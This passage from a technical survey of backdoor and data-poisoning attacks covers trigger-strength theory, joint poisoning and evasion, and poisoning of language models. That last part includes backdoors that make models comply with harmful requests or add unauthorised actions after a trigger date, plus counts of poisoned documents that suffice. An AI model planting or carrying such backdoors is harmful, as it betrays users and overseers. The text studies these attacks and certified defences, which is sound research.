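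The detection result is even harder to transfer. Adversarial training only approximates the minimum of the robust loss, and a defender rarely knows which triggers to guard against. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that protection depended heavily on the type of changes used in training. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against the common patch triggers, but satisfactory protection against different types of backdoor required a combination of methods. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, several experimental studies have found that making a model robust to certain evasion attacks can even leave it more vulnerable to backdoors.

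## How do the number of poisoned examples and the trigger's strength trade off?

Spare capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but an attacker still has to decide how many examples to poison and how strong to make the trigger. A trigger's strength is the Euclidean length of the change it makes to an input. A stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned examples, and how much stronger it must be depends heavily on how flexible the classifier is.

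### Keeping triggered inputs away from natural ones

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied an attacker who picks each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger to it and labels it 0. At test time, the attacker adds the same trigger to new inputs. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1. Its risk can be measured as the average gap between this estimate and the correct probability. On triggered inputs, the attacker's target of zero replaces the correct probability, so a low risk there means the backdoor works.

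Let s be the length of the trigger. The bounds use three quantities:

- R is the learner's risk on fresh draws from the poisoned mixture of clean and triggered examples. It usually shrinks as the sample grows.
- h is the chance that a natural input lies more than s/4 from the mean of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the two classes differ, h is the larger of the two chances.)
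- g is the lowest density of natural inputs with label 1 in a small region about one trigger length from their class mean.

The upper bounds are then

risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + h) / (1 − ρ),

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + h) / ρ.

The analysis requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the two class means, measured along the trigger's direction. A trigger perpendicular to the line between the means always satisfies this.

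Triggered inputs make up only a share ρ of the mixture, so a learner can have a low average error and still get most of them wrong. That is why the second bound divides by ρ. With 5% of the data poisoned, it multiplies R + h by 20, compared with 1.05 in the bound for clean inputs.

The lower bounds have the same structure, with constants C₁ and C₂ that depend on the clean data:

risk on clean inputs ≥ C₁ρg − C₂R,

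risk on triggered inputs ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂R.

If triggered inputs fall in a region where natural inputs with label 1 also occur, no classifier can be right about both, and the share of poisoned examples determines which it gets wrong more often. More data reduces R but doesn't change g, so only a different trigger removes this part of the risk.

For example, suppose natural inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 along the direction of a perpendicular trigger, and the learner has so much data that R/ρ is negligible. The upper bound then guarantees a risk of at most 5% on triggered inputs if the trigger has length 12.1 at ρ = 5%, 13.9 at ρ = 1%, or 16.2 at ρ = 0.1%. These lengths are sufficient, but much shorter triggers can work. Making the trigger a third longer lets the attacker poison a fiftieth as many examples with the same guarantee, but R must also fall fifty-fold to keep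 R/ρ as small, which may take far more data.

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the risks on clean and on triggered inputs are both within a constant factor of what the learner would achieve on clean data without poisoning. For Gaussian data and a fixed ρ, they prove that a successful attack needs a trigger whose length is at least of order √(ln n), where n is the size of the training set. Going from 10,000 examples to a million raises the required length by only about 22%.

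The trigger's length has to grow with the training set only because of this definition of success. The clean learner's risk keeps falling as data accumulates, so the overlap between triggered and natural inputs has to fall with it. An attacker who is content to fool the classifier 95% of the time can use the same trigger however large the training set is. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the definition can also be too lenient, because the constant factor can be so large that the backdoor rarely works at any realistic sample size.

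Wang and colleagues tested a square patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, the backdoor's success rate rose from 87% to 99% and accuracy on clean images rose from 90% to 93%, so the stronger trigger was better for the attacker on both measures.

### A training trigger that is too strong

An attacker often has much less freedom at test time than in training. The size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited, but the attacker can use a larger one in a poisoned training image, so it seems natural to make the training trigger as strong as possible.

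With a linear classifier, making the trigger stronger in training than at test time can backfire. Suppose a spammer repeats a nonsense word 100 times in every poisoned message but can use it only once in real spam. The filter has to lower the poisoned messages' scores by some fixed amount, and with 100 copies a tiny weight on the word is enough, so a single copy has almost no effect on the score of real spam. A very weak training trigger fails for a different reason. Fitting the poisoned messages would then take a large weight, and if the word also varies naturally, that weight would disturb the scores of many clean messages, so the learner mostly leaves the poisoned ones misclassified.

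Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, worked this out for high-dimensional data. Their model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The attack and the training go as follows:

1. The attacker selects a fraction φ of the training set, all from class −1.
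2. The attacker adds αv to each selected input, where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the training strength, and changes the label to +1.
3. The learner chooses a weight vector θ that minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². It answers +1 when θ·x is positive.
4. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger in the same direction v but with a fixed strength α_test.

The number of features p and the number of examples n grow together, with p/n approaching a constant. This matters because classical theory usually assumes far more examples than features, which is often false for images.

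Two averages describe the trained classifier. The signal weight h_μ is the average of θ·μ and shows how strongly the classifier responds to the real difference between the classes. The trigger weight h_v is the average of θ·v. Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger has almost no overlap with the class difference, which is true of nearly all random directions in high dimensions. For the squared loss, they then prove that, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

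h_v(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

with

A = τφg_v · (1 + 2τ(1 − φ)g_μ),

B = 1 + τg_μ,

C = τφg_v · (1 + τ(1 − φ)g_μ).

Here g_μ = μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ and g_v = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v. The number τ corrects for limited data and approaches 1 when examples greatly outnumber features.

The trigger weight grows in proportion to α when α is small, peaks at α = √(B/C), and shrinks like 1/α when α is large. Flynn and colleagues prove that in logistic regression the trigger weight also peaks at some finite strength, and eventually falls at least as fast as ln(α)/α. The logistic loss barely changes once an example is safely on the correct side of the boundary, so strongly triggered examples stop influencing the weights.

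The two weights determine how well the attack works. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the trigger succeeds on a fraction

Φ((α_test · h_v − h_μ) / σ)

of class −1 inputs, and clean accuracy is Φ(h_μ/σ).

Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers are better, which is consistent with the peak because their attacker uses the same strength in training and at test time. In the linear model, such a trigger shifts the score by α · h_v = Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises with α and levels off at A/C. Strengthening the training trigger hurts the attacker only when they can't strengthen the test trigger to match.

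Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already studied equal strengths in a simpler model, where the clean data contain no difference between the classes. With unit noise and a negligible penalty, the formula above then gives a shift of φα²/(1 + φα²). The shift depends only on the product φα², so an attacker who poisons half as many examples needs a trigger √2 times as strong to get the same shift. Their own formula gives twice this shift, which can't be right, because inputs with very strong triggers would then score near 2 when their training label is 1. In their tests on MNIST and ImageNet, the attack's success rose steeply with the first poisoned examples and then levelled off, as a formula of this shape predicts.

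### The simplest case

Suppose the learner uses the squared loss with a negligible penalty and has far more examples than features. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and μ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the trigger. Then τ, g_μ and g_v are all 1, and the formula becomes

h_v(α) = φ(3 − 2φ)α / (2 + φ(2 − φ)α²).

The trigger weight is largest when α² = 2/(φ(2 − φ)), so the best training strength α is about 4.5 for φ = 5% and 10 for φ = 1%.

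The test trigger flips an input at the mean of class −1 once α_test · h_v exceeds h_μ, and the same strength flips half of all class −1 inputs. An evader who can move inputs in any direction would instead move them straight towards the classifier's boundary. The table shows the distance to the boundary along each path when 5% of the data is poisoned.

| Training strength α | Trigger weight h_v | Signal weight h_μ | Test trigger needed | Distance needed by a free evader |
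|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 0.99 |

Without poisoning, the free evader needs a distance of 1, and no trigger in direction v works at any strength. Poisoning 5% of the data therefore lets the fixed trigger work but shortens the free evader's distance by only 6%. With 1% poisoned, the fixed trigger needs a strength of 6.6, and the free evader needs a distance of 0.99. To flip 90% of class −1 inputs with 5% poisoned, the fixed trigger needs a strength of 6.7, and the free evader needs a distance of 2.2.

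An attacker who can study the trained classifier and alter each input separately therefore gains little from this kind of poisoning. The benefit goes almost entirely to attackers who reuse one trigger across inputs.

That comparison counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label. Under error-region risk, with the more likely class at each point as the true label, the free evader gains much more from poisoning. Without poisoning, the learner finds the best possible boundary, so there is no error region. With 5% poisoned, the boundary tilts by about 19 degrees, and the evader can move an input from the class mean into the error region with a shift of 0.94. Poisoning barely changes the distance to the boundary, but it makes these errors possible, much as in the impossibility theorem.

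The attacker also gains little from choosing the training strength separately from the test strength. At φ = 5%, flipping a class-mean input takes a trigger strength of 3.0 if the two must be equal, and 2.9 with the best separate choice. At φ = 1%, the required strength falls from 7.0 to 6.6.

In this example, at φ = 5%, adding more poisoned examples reduces the trigger weight h_v once the training strength exceeds about 47. The signal weight falls by a slightly larger proportion, so the extra examples still help the attacker a little.

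### Why clean accuracy can rise

The signal weight in the table rises with the training strength. Flynn and colleagues prove this in general for the squared loss and conclude that stronger training triggers improve clean accuracy. The learner can fit strongly triggered examples using the trigger alone, so their wrong labels interfere less with what it learns from the other features.

But accuracy depends on σ as well as on h_μ. In the simplest case, it starts at 84.1% for α = 0, falls to 82.7% near the strength at which the attack works best, and then rises back towards 84.1%. When α is 0, the mislabelled examples shrink the weights without turning the boundary, so they don't reduce accuracy.

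With limited data, random errors in the weights also add noise to every score, and a larger signal weight stands out better against this noise. For the worked example with 0.32 features per training example, the theory gives a clean accuracy of 74.1% at α = 0, 74.6% at the peak of the attack and 76.0% at α = 20, compared with 76.4% without poisoning. Very strong triggers therefore restore most of the accuracy lost to the mislabelled examples, while the backdoor becomes less effective.

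The argument from signal weight to accuracy leaves out what the trigger itself adds to the variance of the scores. This omission seems safe for CIFAR-10, where Flynn and colleagues calculated that the trigger accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the noise due to limited data.

Clean accuracy may therefore be lower when a weak training trigger leaves almost no backdoor than when a stronger trigger creates an effective one.

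### Choosing a direction

The trigger's direction affects h_v only through g_v. At any given training strength, the trigger weight is largest when v points in the direction where the data vary least. Clean inputs differ little in that direction, so a large weight there hardly affects their scores, and training does little to reduce it. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Gaussian data, because the density of natural inputs falls fastest in the direction of lowest variance.

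In the simplest case, reducing the standard deviation along the trigger from 1 to 0.1 shrinks all the trigger strengths tenfold. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the best training strength is 0.45, and a test trigger of 0.29 is enough to flip the classification of a class-mean input, while clean accuracy stays the same.

This also changes what poisoning does for a free evader. If the fixed trigger needs strength t, the free evader needs

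t / √(1 + t²).

For t = 2.9 this is 0.94, but for t = 0.29 it is 0.27, down from 1 without poisoning. The boundary has turned so far that the trigger's direction is nearly the shortest way across it. Poisoning therefore helps a fixed trigger far more than a free evader when the trigger's direction is as noisy as the others, but it helps both when the trigger lies in a direction with little noise.

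Wang and colleagues prove that if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any nonzero length in that direction succeeds by their definition. Their result applies to a learner with unlimited data that can separate arbitrarily close groups of points. In the linear model, a penalty on large weights acts like an extra variance of λ/τ in every direction, so a trigger needs some minimum strength even where the clean data don't vary.

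Wang and colleagues tested triggers in different directions on two Gaussian classes in the plane, with 100 training examples, 20% of them poisoned. The backdoor worked best when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class means. This was also the direction of lowest variance, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of low variance from the benefit of avoiding the class difference. On CIFAR-10, they found that three stealthy attacks changed low-variance features more, relative to those features' natural spread, than a plain corner patch did. One of these attacks, WaNet, warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a visible mark.

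### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images and 5% poisoning. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the top left corner. They kept the test strength at 0.5, which changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 14% of the full range, and tried training strengths from 0 to 1.5.

With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the training strength, while the attack's success rate peaked and then declined. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance as the photographs gave results close to those for the photographs and to the theoretical curves, so the Gaussian assumption seems to introduce little error for a linear classifier.

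Over 25 runs with a ResNet-18 network, clean accuracy also rose with the trigger's training strength, and the attack worked best at a finite strength. Flynn and colleagues also tested triggers in 20 directions with different amounts of natural variation, using a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. Triggers in low-variance directions worked best. The theory doesn't cover nonlinear networks like this one. The agreement is encouraging but limited, since the experiments used only two classes, one poisoning rate and one network.

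### Linear and flexible classifiers

In the linear model, poisoning fewer examples requires a much stronger trigger. For small φ, the trigger strength needed at test time in the simplest case is about 2/(3√φ), so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. The bounds of Wang and colleagues suggested a much smaller increase, because their learner can give different answers in different regions, while a linear classifier has to apply the same trigger weight everywhere.

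To compare the two, consider an ideal flexible classifier that knows the exact probability of each label at every point of the poisoned data. It gives a triggered class-mean input the label +1 as soon as examples with that label are in the majority there. At a distance α from the class mean, clean examples of class −1 are rarer by a factor of e^(−α²/2), so even a few poisoned examples soon outnumber them. In the simplest case, this happens at

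α = √(2 · ln((0.43 − φ)/φ)).

The next table gives the trigger strength that flips a class-mean input.

| Share poisoned | Linear classifier, same strength in training and test | Linear classifier, best training strength | Ideal flexible classifier, same strength in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.01% | 71 | 67 | 4.1 |

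Against the flexible classifier, an attacker who makes the trigger about twice as strong can poison 500 times fewer examples. However, the last column assumes that the training set contains enough poisoned examples for the classifier to learn the pattern. If 0.01% of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, there would be only one poisoned example.

*SoK* (2023), an experimental comparison of triggers for image classifiers, is fairly consistent with this pattern. Raising the poisoning rate could greatly improve the attack when the patch was small, but made almost no difference when it was large. Patch size isn't quite the same as strength, but a larger patch does move an image farther from the original. Models with more weights were also easier to backdoor.

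### A single poisoned example

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed as the poisoned share approaches zero. With one poisoned example among n, their bound for triggered inputs multiplies R + h by n, so it is usually uninformative. Peinemann and colleagues' attack can still succeed with a single strong poisoned example. Their attacker picks a random direction and needs to know only the size of the training set, the largest length R_max of a clean input, the training method and the range of the classifier's outputs.

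For a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which ignores examples that are correct by a comfortable margin, the poisoned example needs a length above

½ · (nκR_max + √(n²κ²R_max² + 4/c)).

The weight of the training loss relative to the penalty is c, and κ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the random direction and any clean input. In 10,000 dimensions with 10,000 clean examples, the limit κ = 0.05 holds more than 99% of the time. With R_max = 1 and c = 1, the poisoned example must then be about 500 times as long as the longest clean input. The required length grows with n because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean example pushes the trigger weight in the wrong direction. If the random direction is one that the clean inputs don't use, they have no effect on the trigger weight, and a length of 1 is enough.

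The test trigger in this attack is the poisoned example multiplied by the limit on the classifier's outputs, so it can be as extreme as that example. This suits an attacker who can submit any numbers, but not one with a small evasion budget. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter examples succeeded every time on real datasets, without a visible loss of clean accuracy. They didn't study whether a defender would notice these examples, and an input hundreds of times longer than any other would be easy to filter out.

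The proof also extends to networks with several layers of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a network has no constant terms, multiplying an input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. So once the network gives the poisoned example a positive score, the attacker can add a large enough multiple of that example to any clean input to outweigh it. The proof requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It also requires that the network have no constant terms, but most practical networks have them.

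### What the linear model leaves out

In a linear classifier, making the test trigger stronger always helps the attack, because the trigger's effect on the score is proportional to its strength. A neural network can instead learn to recognise a particular pattern, and may not respond to an exaggerated version of it. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that success depended on the test trigger having the same location and appearance as in training. A mismatch in strength may therefore make the attack less effective in networks, which would favour training strengths closer to the test strength than the linear formula gives.

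Flynn and colleagues also assume that the attacker uses one trigger and poisons a random selection of examples from one class. A real attacker could choose which examples to poison, design each one separately, or optimise the poisoning and the test-time changes together. Wang and colleagues cite a method that already uses different triggers in training and at test time, but its purpose is to make poisoned examples harder to tell apart from clean ones inside the network. For an attacker with that aim, the best trigger strength in training also depends on what the defender can detect, which the linear model does not include.

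## What happens when neural networks are attacked in training and at test together?

An attacker who controls both stages can design the poisoning and the test-time change to work together. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic experiments of this kind on neural networks and found that a little of one attack can replace a lot of the other. But their attacker could retrain the network directly, which gives far more power than adding examples to someone else's training set. The results are more complicated in experiments that measure poisoning by the number of poisoned examples.

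### Optimising both sides together

The attack starts from a clean network θ₀, an input x₀ and a wrong label t. The attacker looks for a network θ and an input x that

minimise loss(θ, x, t), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ b and D(θ, θ₀) ≤ a.

The loss is small when θ confidently gives x the label t. As before, b is the evasion budget. D measures how much the two networks' answers differ on other inputs, and the bound a limits this difference because a network that made mistakes everywhere would attract attention. The attack is pure evasion when a = 0 and pure poisoning when b = 0. If one fixed change has to work on every input, the attack is a backdoor.

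Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so Pang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the input with the network fixed and retraining the network with the input fixed, usually for fewer than 20 rounds.

The attacks targeted 1,000 test images from each of four datasets, with a random wrong label for each image. The last column of the table shows how much poisoning alone reduced accuracy on other images when the attack had to make the network 90% confident in the wrong label.

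| Images | Network | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy lost to pure poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 0.12 points |
| ImageNet subset, 20 classes | ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 3.83 points |
| Skin lesions, 7 diagnoses | ResNet-101 | 88.2% | 1.62 points |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 0.27 points |

On traffic signs, an input change 5% as large as pure evasion needs reduced the accuracy loss by more than 48%. Conversely, on CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the accuracy loss from pure poisoning reduced the necessary input change by 37%.

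The 48% reduction in accuracy loss on traffic signs amounts to about 0.13 percentage points, and a defender would probably not notice the loss with or without it. The attacker benefits more on CIFAR-10, where a much smaller input change comes with roughly one extra mistake in 8,000 images.

The joint attack also reached confidence levels that neither attack reached alone. On skin lesions, with each relative budget at 0.2, evasion alone gave the wrong diagnosis an average confidence of about 0.25, poisoning alone about 0.4, and the two together more than 0.8. On all four datasets, the joint attack could reach a confidence of 1, while either attack alone stayed below 0.9 even with its full relative budget.

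Pang and colleagues call this mutual amplification, but some of it may come from measuring success as a probability. Suppose a network initially assigns a 2% probability to the wrong diagnosis. If one attack alone raises this to 25%, it multiplies the odds by about 16. If the other alone raises it to 40%, it multiplies them by about 33. A joint attack that multiplied the odds by both factors would raise the probability to 92%. This calculation is rough because the reported figures are averages over many images, but it shows that two attacks that reach 25% and 40% separately can exceed 80% together without strengthening each other.

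A better test of joint planning is to compare it with the same two attacks prepared one after the other. Pang and colleagues made this comparison with an existing backdoor method that designs the trigger first and then retrains the network. On traffic signs, with a patch 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, designing the trigger and the network together raised the success rate by 39 percentage points.

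### Why a small change to the input saves so much accuracy

Pang and colleagues explain the uneven exchange with the geometry of the network's decision boundary. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies a distance h from it. An evader has to move the input by h to cross the boundary, while a poisoner can instead push the boundary out by h, in a bulge shaped like a spherical cap. The network's label for any other input inside the cap changes too, so the accuracy loss is proportional to the cap's volume.

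If the evader moves the input a fraction z of the distance, the bulge only has to reach (1 − z)h. In d dimensions, the volume of a shallow cap is proportional to its height to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 50, moving the input 5% of the way shrinks the volume by 73%. The volume of deeper caps shrinks by less, but Pang and colleagues prove that the proportion of accuracy loss avoided always exceeds the proportion of the distance moved.

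The trade-off curve from the impossibility theorem bends the same way, so in both cases an attacker capable of poisoning and evasion should rarely rely on only one. But the cap argument assumes that the poisoner can freely reshape the decision boundary around a single point.

Adversarial retraining, which continues training on inputs that fool the current network, did not reliably remove the poisoning. It made the networks much more robust to ordinary evasion, but the joint attack still worked, usually with far smaller input changes than ordinary evasion used. Adversarial training stopped the backdoor in Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, but they trained their network that way from the start, whereas the retraining here began with a network the attacker had already poisoned.

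The limit a can't be converted into a number of poisoned examples. Each round of retraining mixed the original data with copies of the altered input, as many as half a training batch. The attacker then supplies the network to the victim, as a seller of pretrained models could. This attacker also knows the target image in advance, unlike the poisoner in the hybrid attack of Diochnos and colleagues. The experiments show how easily a network's boundary can bend towards one input, but they don't measure how much training data an outsider would have to corrupt to do this.

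### Patch size and poisoning rate

Experiments on backdoors do take the number of poisoned examples into account. *SoK* covers more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers, with four network designs and three datasets. Its experiments with square patches varied the patch's width from 4% to 8% of the image's width and the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2%. In a linear classifier, these two ranges would affect the backdoor about equally, because doubling a patch's width quadruples its area, which strengthens the backdoor as much as quadrupling the poisoning rate.

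In the experiments, size mattered more. With 1% of the images poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate against a ResNet from about 40% to over 90%. But there were many exceptions. On TinyImageNet photographs, patches mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST digit had little effect because the background is already black. For one network on CIFAR-10, changing a small patch from black to white raised success from 10% to almost 90%. The length of the change to an image is therefore only a rough guide to a trigger's strength.

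These classifiers reused most of their layers from networks trained on other images, and those layers stayed fixed. A small patch may have failed because the fixed layers hardly responded to it. The backdoor almost completely failed on one design, AlexNet, until the experimenters trained more of its layers.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, tested this effect by training networks with fixed internal features and networks that learned their features on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. At every poisoning rate, attacks on the networks that learned their features reached success rates of 60% and 90% with a weaker trigger than attacks on the networks with fixed features. In their theory, an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger about three times as strong against a network that learns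 its features, and ten times as strong against a linear classifier.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, suggest that the share of poisoned data may matter more than the size of the trigger patch, the opposite of what *SoK* concluded. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert's actions, in this case driving a simulated racing car. The poisoner placed a small red square in some of the frames where the expert accelerated but left the recorded actions correct, so this was clean-label poisoning. With 5% of the acceleration frames poisoned, which is 2.31% of all the data, a three-by-three-pixel square made the network accelerate in 96% of test frames, compared with 31% without a patch. Squares larger than about five by five pixels worked no better.

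The two studies probably disagree less than it seems, because patch size and poisoning rate can each look unimportant when the other is already high enough. At a 5% poisoning rate, the red square already gave the attacker almost complete control, so a larger patch or more poisoning could add little. A fainter patch of random noise worked about 80% of the time at that rate, and the attacker had to poison 20% to 25% of the acceleration frames for near-perfect control.

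Another evasion budget in the driving task is the number of frames in which the trigger may appear. When the red square appeared in 100 frames chosen at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. With the same poisoned data and trigger, the score fell to about −4,700 when the attacker chose frames, also 100, in which the network was very confident in some other action. An attacker who can watch the trained network's outputs may therefore gain more by timing the trigger better than by poisoning more data.

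### Which examples the poison competes with

The poisoning rate is usually the poisoned share of the whole training set, but a backdoor may depend on a much smaller part of it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made MNIST unbalanced by shrinking nine of its ten classes. They added triggers to images from the small classes and labelled them as the large class. The attack worked better the more unbalanced the data were, both with the same number of poisoned images and at the same poisoning rate.

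The second comparison is more surprising, because the attack was more successful with a tenth as many poisoned images. A rate of 0.3% means about 180 poisoned images in the full training set, but only 18 in the most unbalanced version, where the large class was 200 times the size of each small one.

The share of poisoned images within each class helps explain this. In the full set, the poisoner changed about 20 of the 6,000 or so images in each attacked class, or 0.3%. In the most unbalanced set, it changed about two of 30, or 7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability to the network's bias towards the large class. Under either explanation, the total number of poisoned examples and their share of all the data don't measure how hard the attack is.

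Attacks with weak triggers still often fail, even on unbalanced data. With triggers shorter than 0.8 in Euclidean length and a 0.3% poisoning rate, nine kinds of attack succeeded 14% to 36% of the time on balanced data and 22% to 55% of the time on the most unbalanced data.

### A number or a fraction?

The difference between the number of poisoned examples and their fraction of the training set matters most when training sets are huge. Large language models choose each next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, and a backdoor can make them choose badly whenever a trigger phrase appears. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training text, such as 0.1%.

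Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100.

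Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Controlling 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have taken about 155,000 such documents. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still worked about equally well, so larger model size wasn't simply offsetting the effect of the extra clean data.

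With only three poison counts tested, the "near-constant" minimum could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models while staying between 100 and 250. But the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold, so the required share of poison still fell sharply.

This fits the spare-capacity theory, in which clean data without the trigger adds no evidence against the backdoor. Clean training can still have an effect. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

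They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. The clean examples closest to the poisoned ones were harmful requests paired with a refusal, and their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data offers little protection, but it doesn't test whether many more refusals would help.

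Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the two numbers separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Their backdoor made a model add an unauthorised action to its normal work once the date reached a chosen year. Their clean examples were ordinary conversations without the trigger date. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Such backdoors became common in runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples.

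The share of poisoned data still mattered for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The model needs enough poisoned examples to learn the unwanted action and enough clean ones to learn when not to take it. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiment, so their test of the constant-number pattern is much narrower.

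The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour being planted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor meant to make a model issue a particular computer command, even after several later stages of clean training. They counted a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. For a model with four billion parameters and a rare trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the training text gave a success rate of 20% in the run they used for comparison. Poisoning 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, gave only 1.4%, although this was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment.

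With a different trigger, made of ordinary file paths, poisoning 0.1% of the training data succeeded 92.7% of the time. The success rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Hu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their fraction. But they show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors, and that larger models can be easier to attack at the same poisoning rate.

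For general damage, the poisoned fraction of the training data remains the more natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts ordinary text, follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the training tokens. The exponent depends on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the poison competes with clean text about the same things, as in the classical results on noise.

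A backdoor follows the same rule when its trigger also occurs in correctly labelled clean data, as "zebra" does in the earlier spam example. An attacker who can place a few hundred documents on the web therefore loses influence over a model's ordinary behaviour as its training set grows, but may still be able to plant a simple backdoor with a rare trigger.

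## How can random sampling, noise and voting certify a prediction against both budgets?

Experiments with backdoors only measure attacks someone has already devised, and a better attacker may need fewer poisoned examples or a fainter trigger. A certificate proves that no attack within stated budgets can change a given prediction, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Proving this directly for a neural network would require tracing every permitted change to the data through all of training. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating training and prediction as a black box and randomising its inputs.

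### How a vote becomes a proof

Think of the training set S and the test input x as a single pair, (S, x). The defender then does the following:

1. Draw a random version of the pair, for example by picking a random subsample of S and adding noise to the chosen examples and to x.
2. Train a model on the noisy subsample and let it classify the noisy x.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and output the label with the most votes.

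An adversary who corrupts the pair changes the distribution of these random versions. If the noise is large compared with the corruption, the clean and corrupted distributions overlap heavily. Let τ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. "The model votes for spam" is an event, so the corruption can change the expected share of votes for spam by at most τ. If the leading label has a share p₁ and the runner-up a share p₂, the prediction can't change as long as

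p₁ − p₂ > 2τ.

If 80% of the models vote for spam and 20% for legitimate, the certificate covers every corruption with τ below 0.3. The proof requires no assumptions about the learner, so it holds even for a network with plenty of spare capacity to learn a backdoor.

In practice the defender may have only the corrupted pair of training set and test input. The certificate is still useful because the limits on changing examples are symmetric. If the clean pair lies within the limits around the corrupted pair, both produce the same prediction.

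### Bagging, RAB and BagFlip

The simplest way to randomise a training set is bagging, which trains each model on a "bag" of k examples drawn at random with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that the majority vote of such models resists a limited amount of poisoning, whatever the learning algorithm. If a fraction q of the training set is poisoned, a bag avoids all of the poison with probability (1 − q)^k, so

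τ = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

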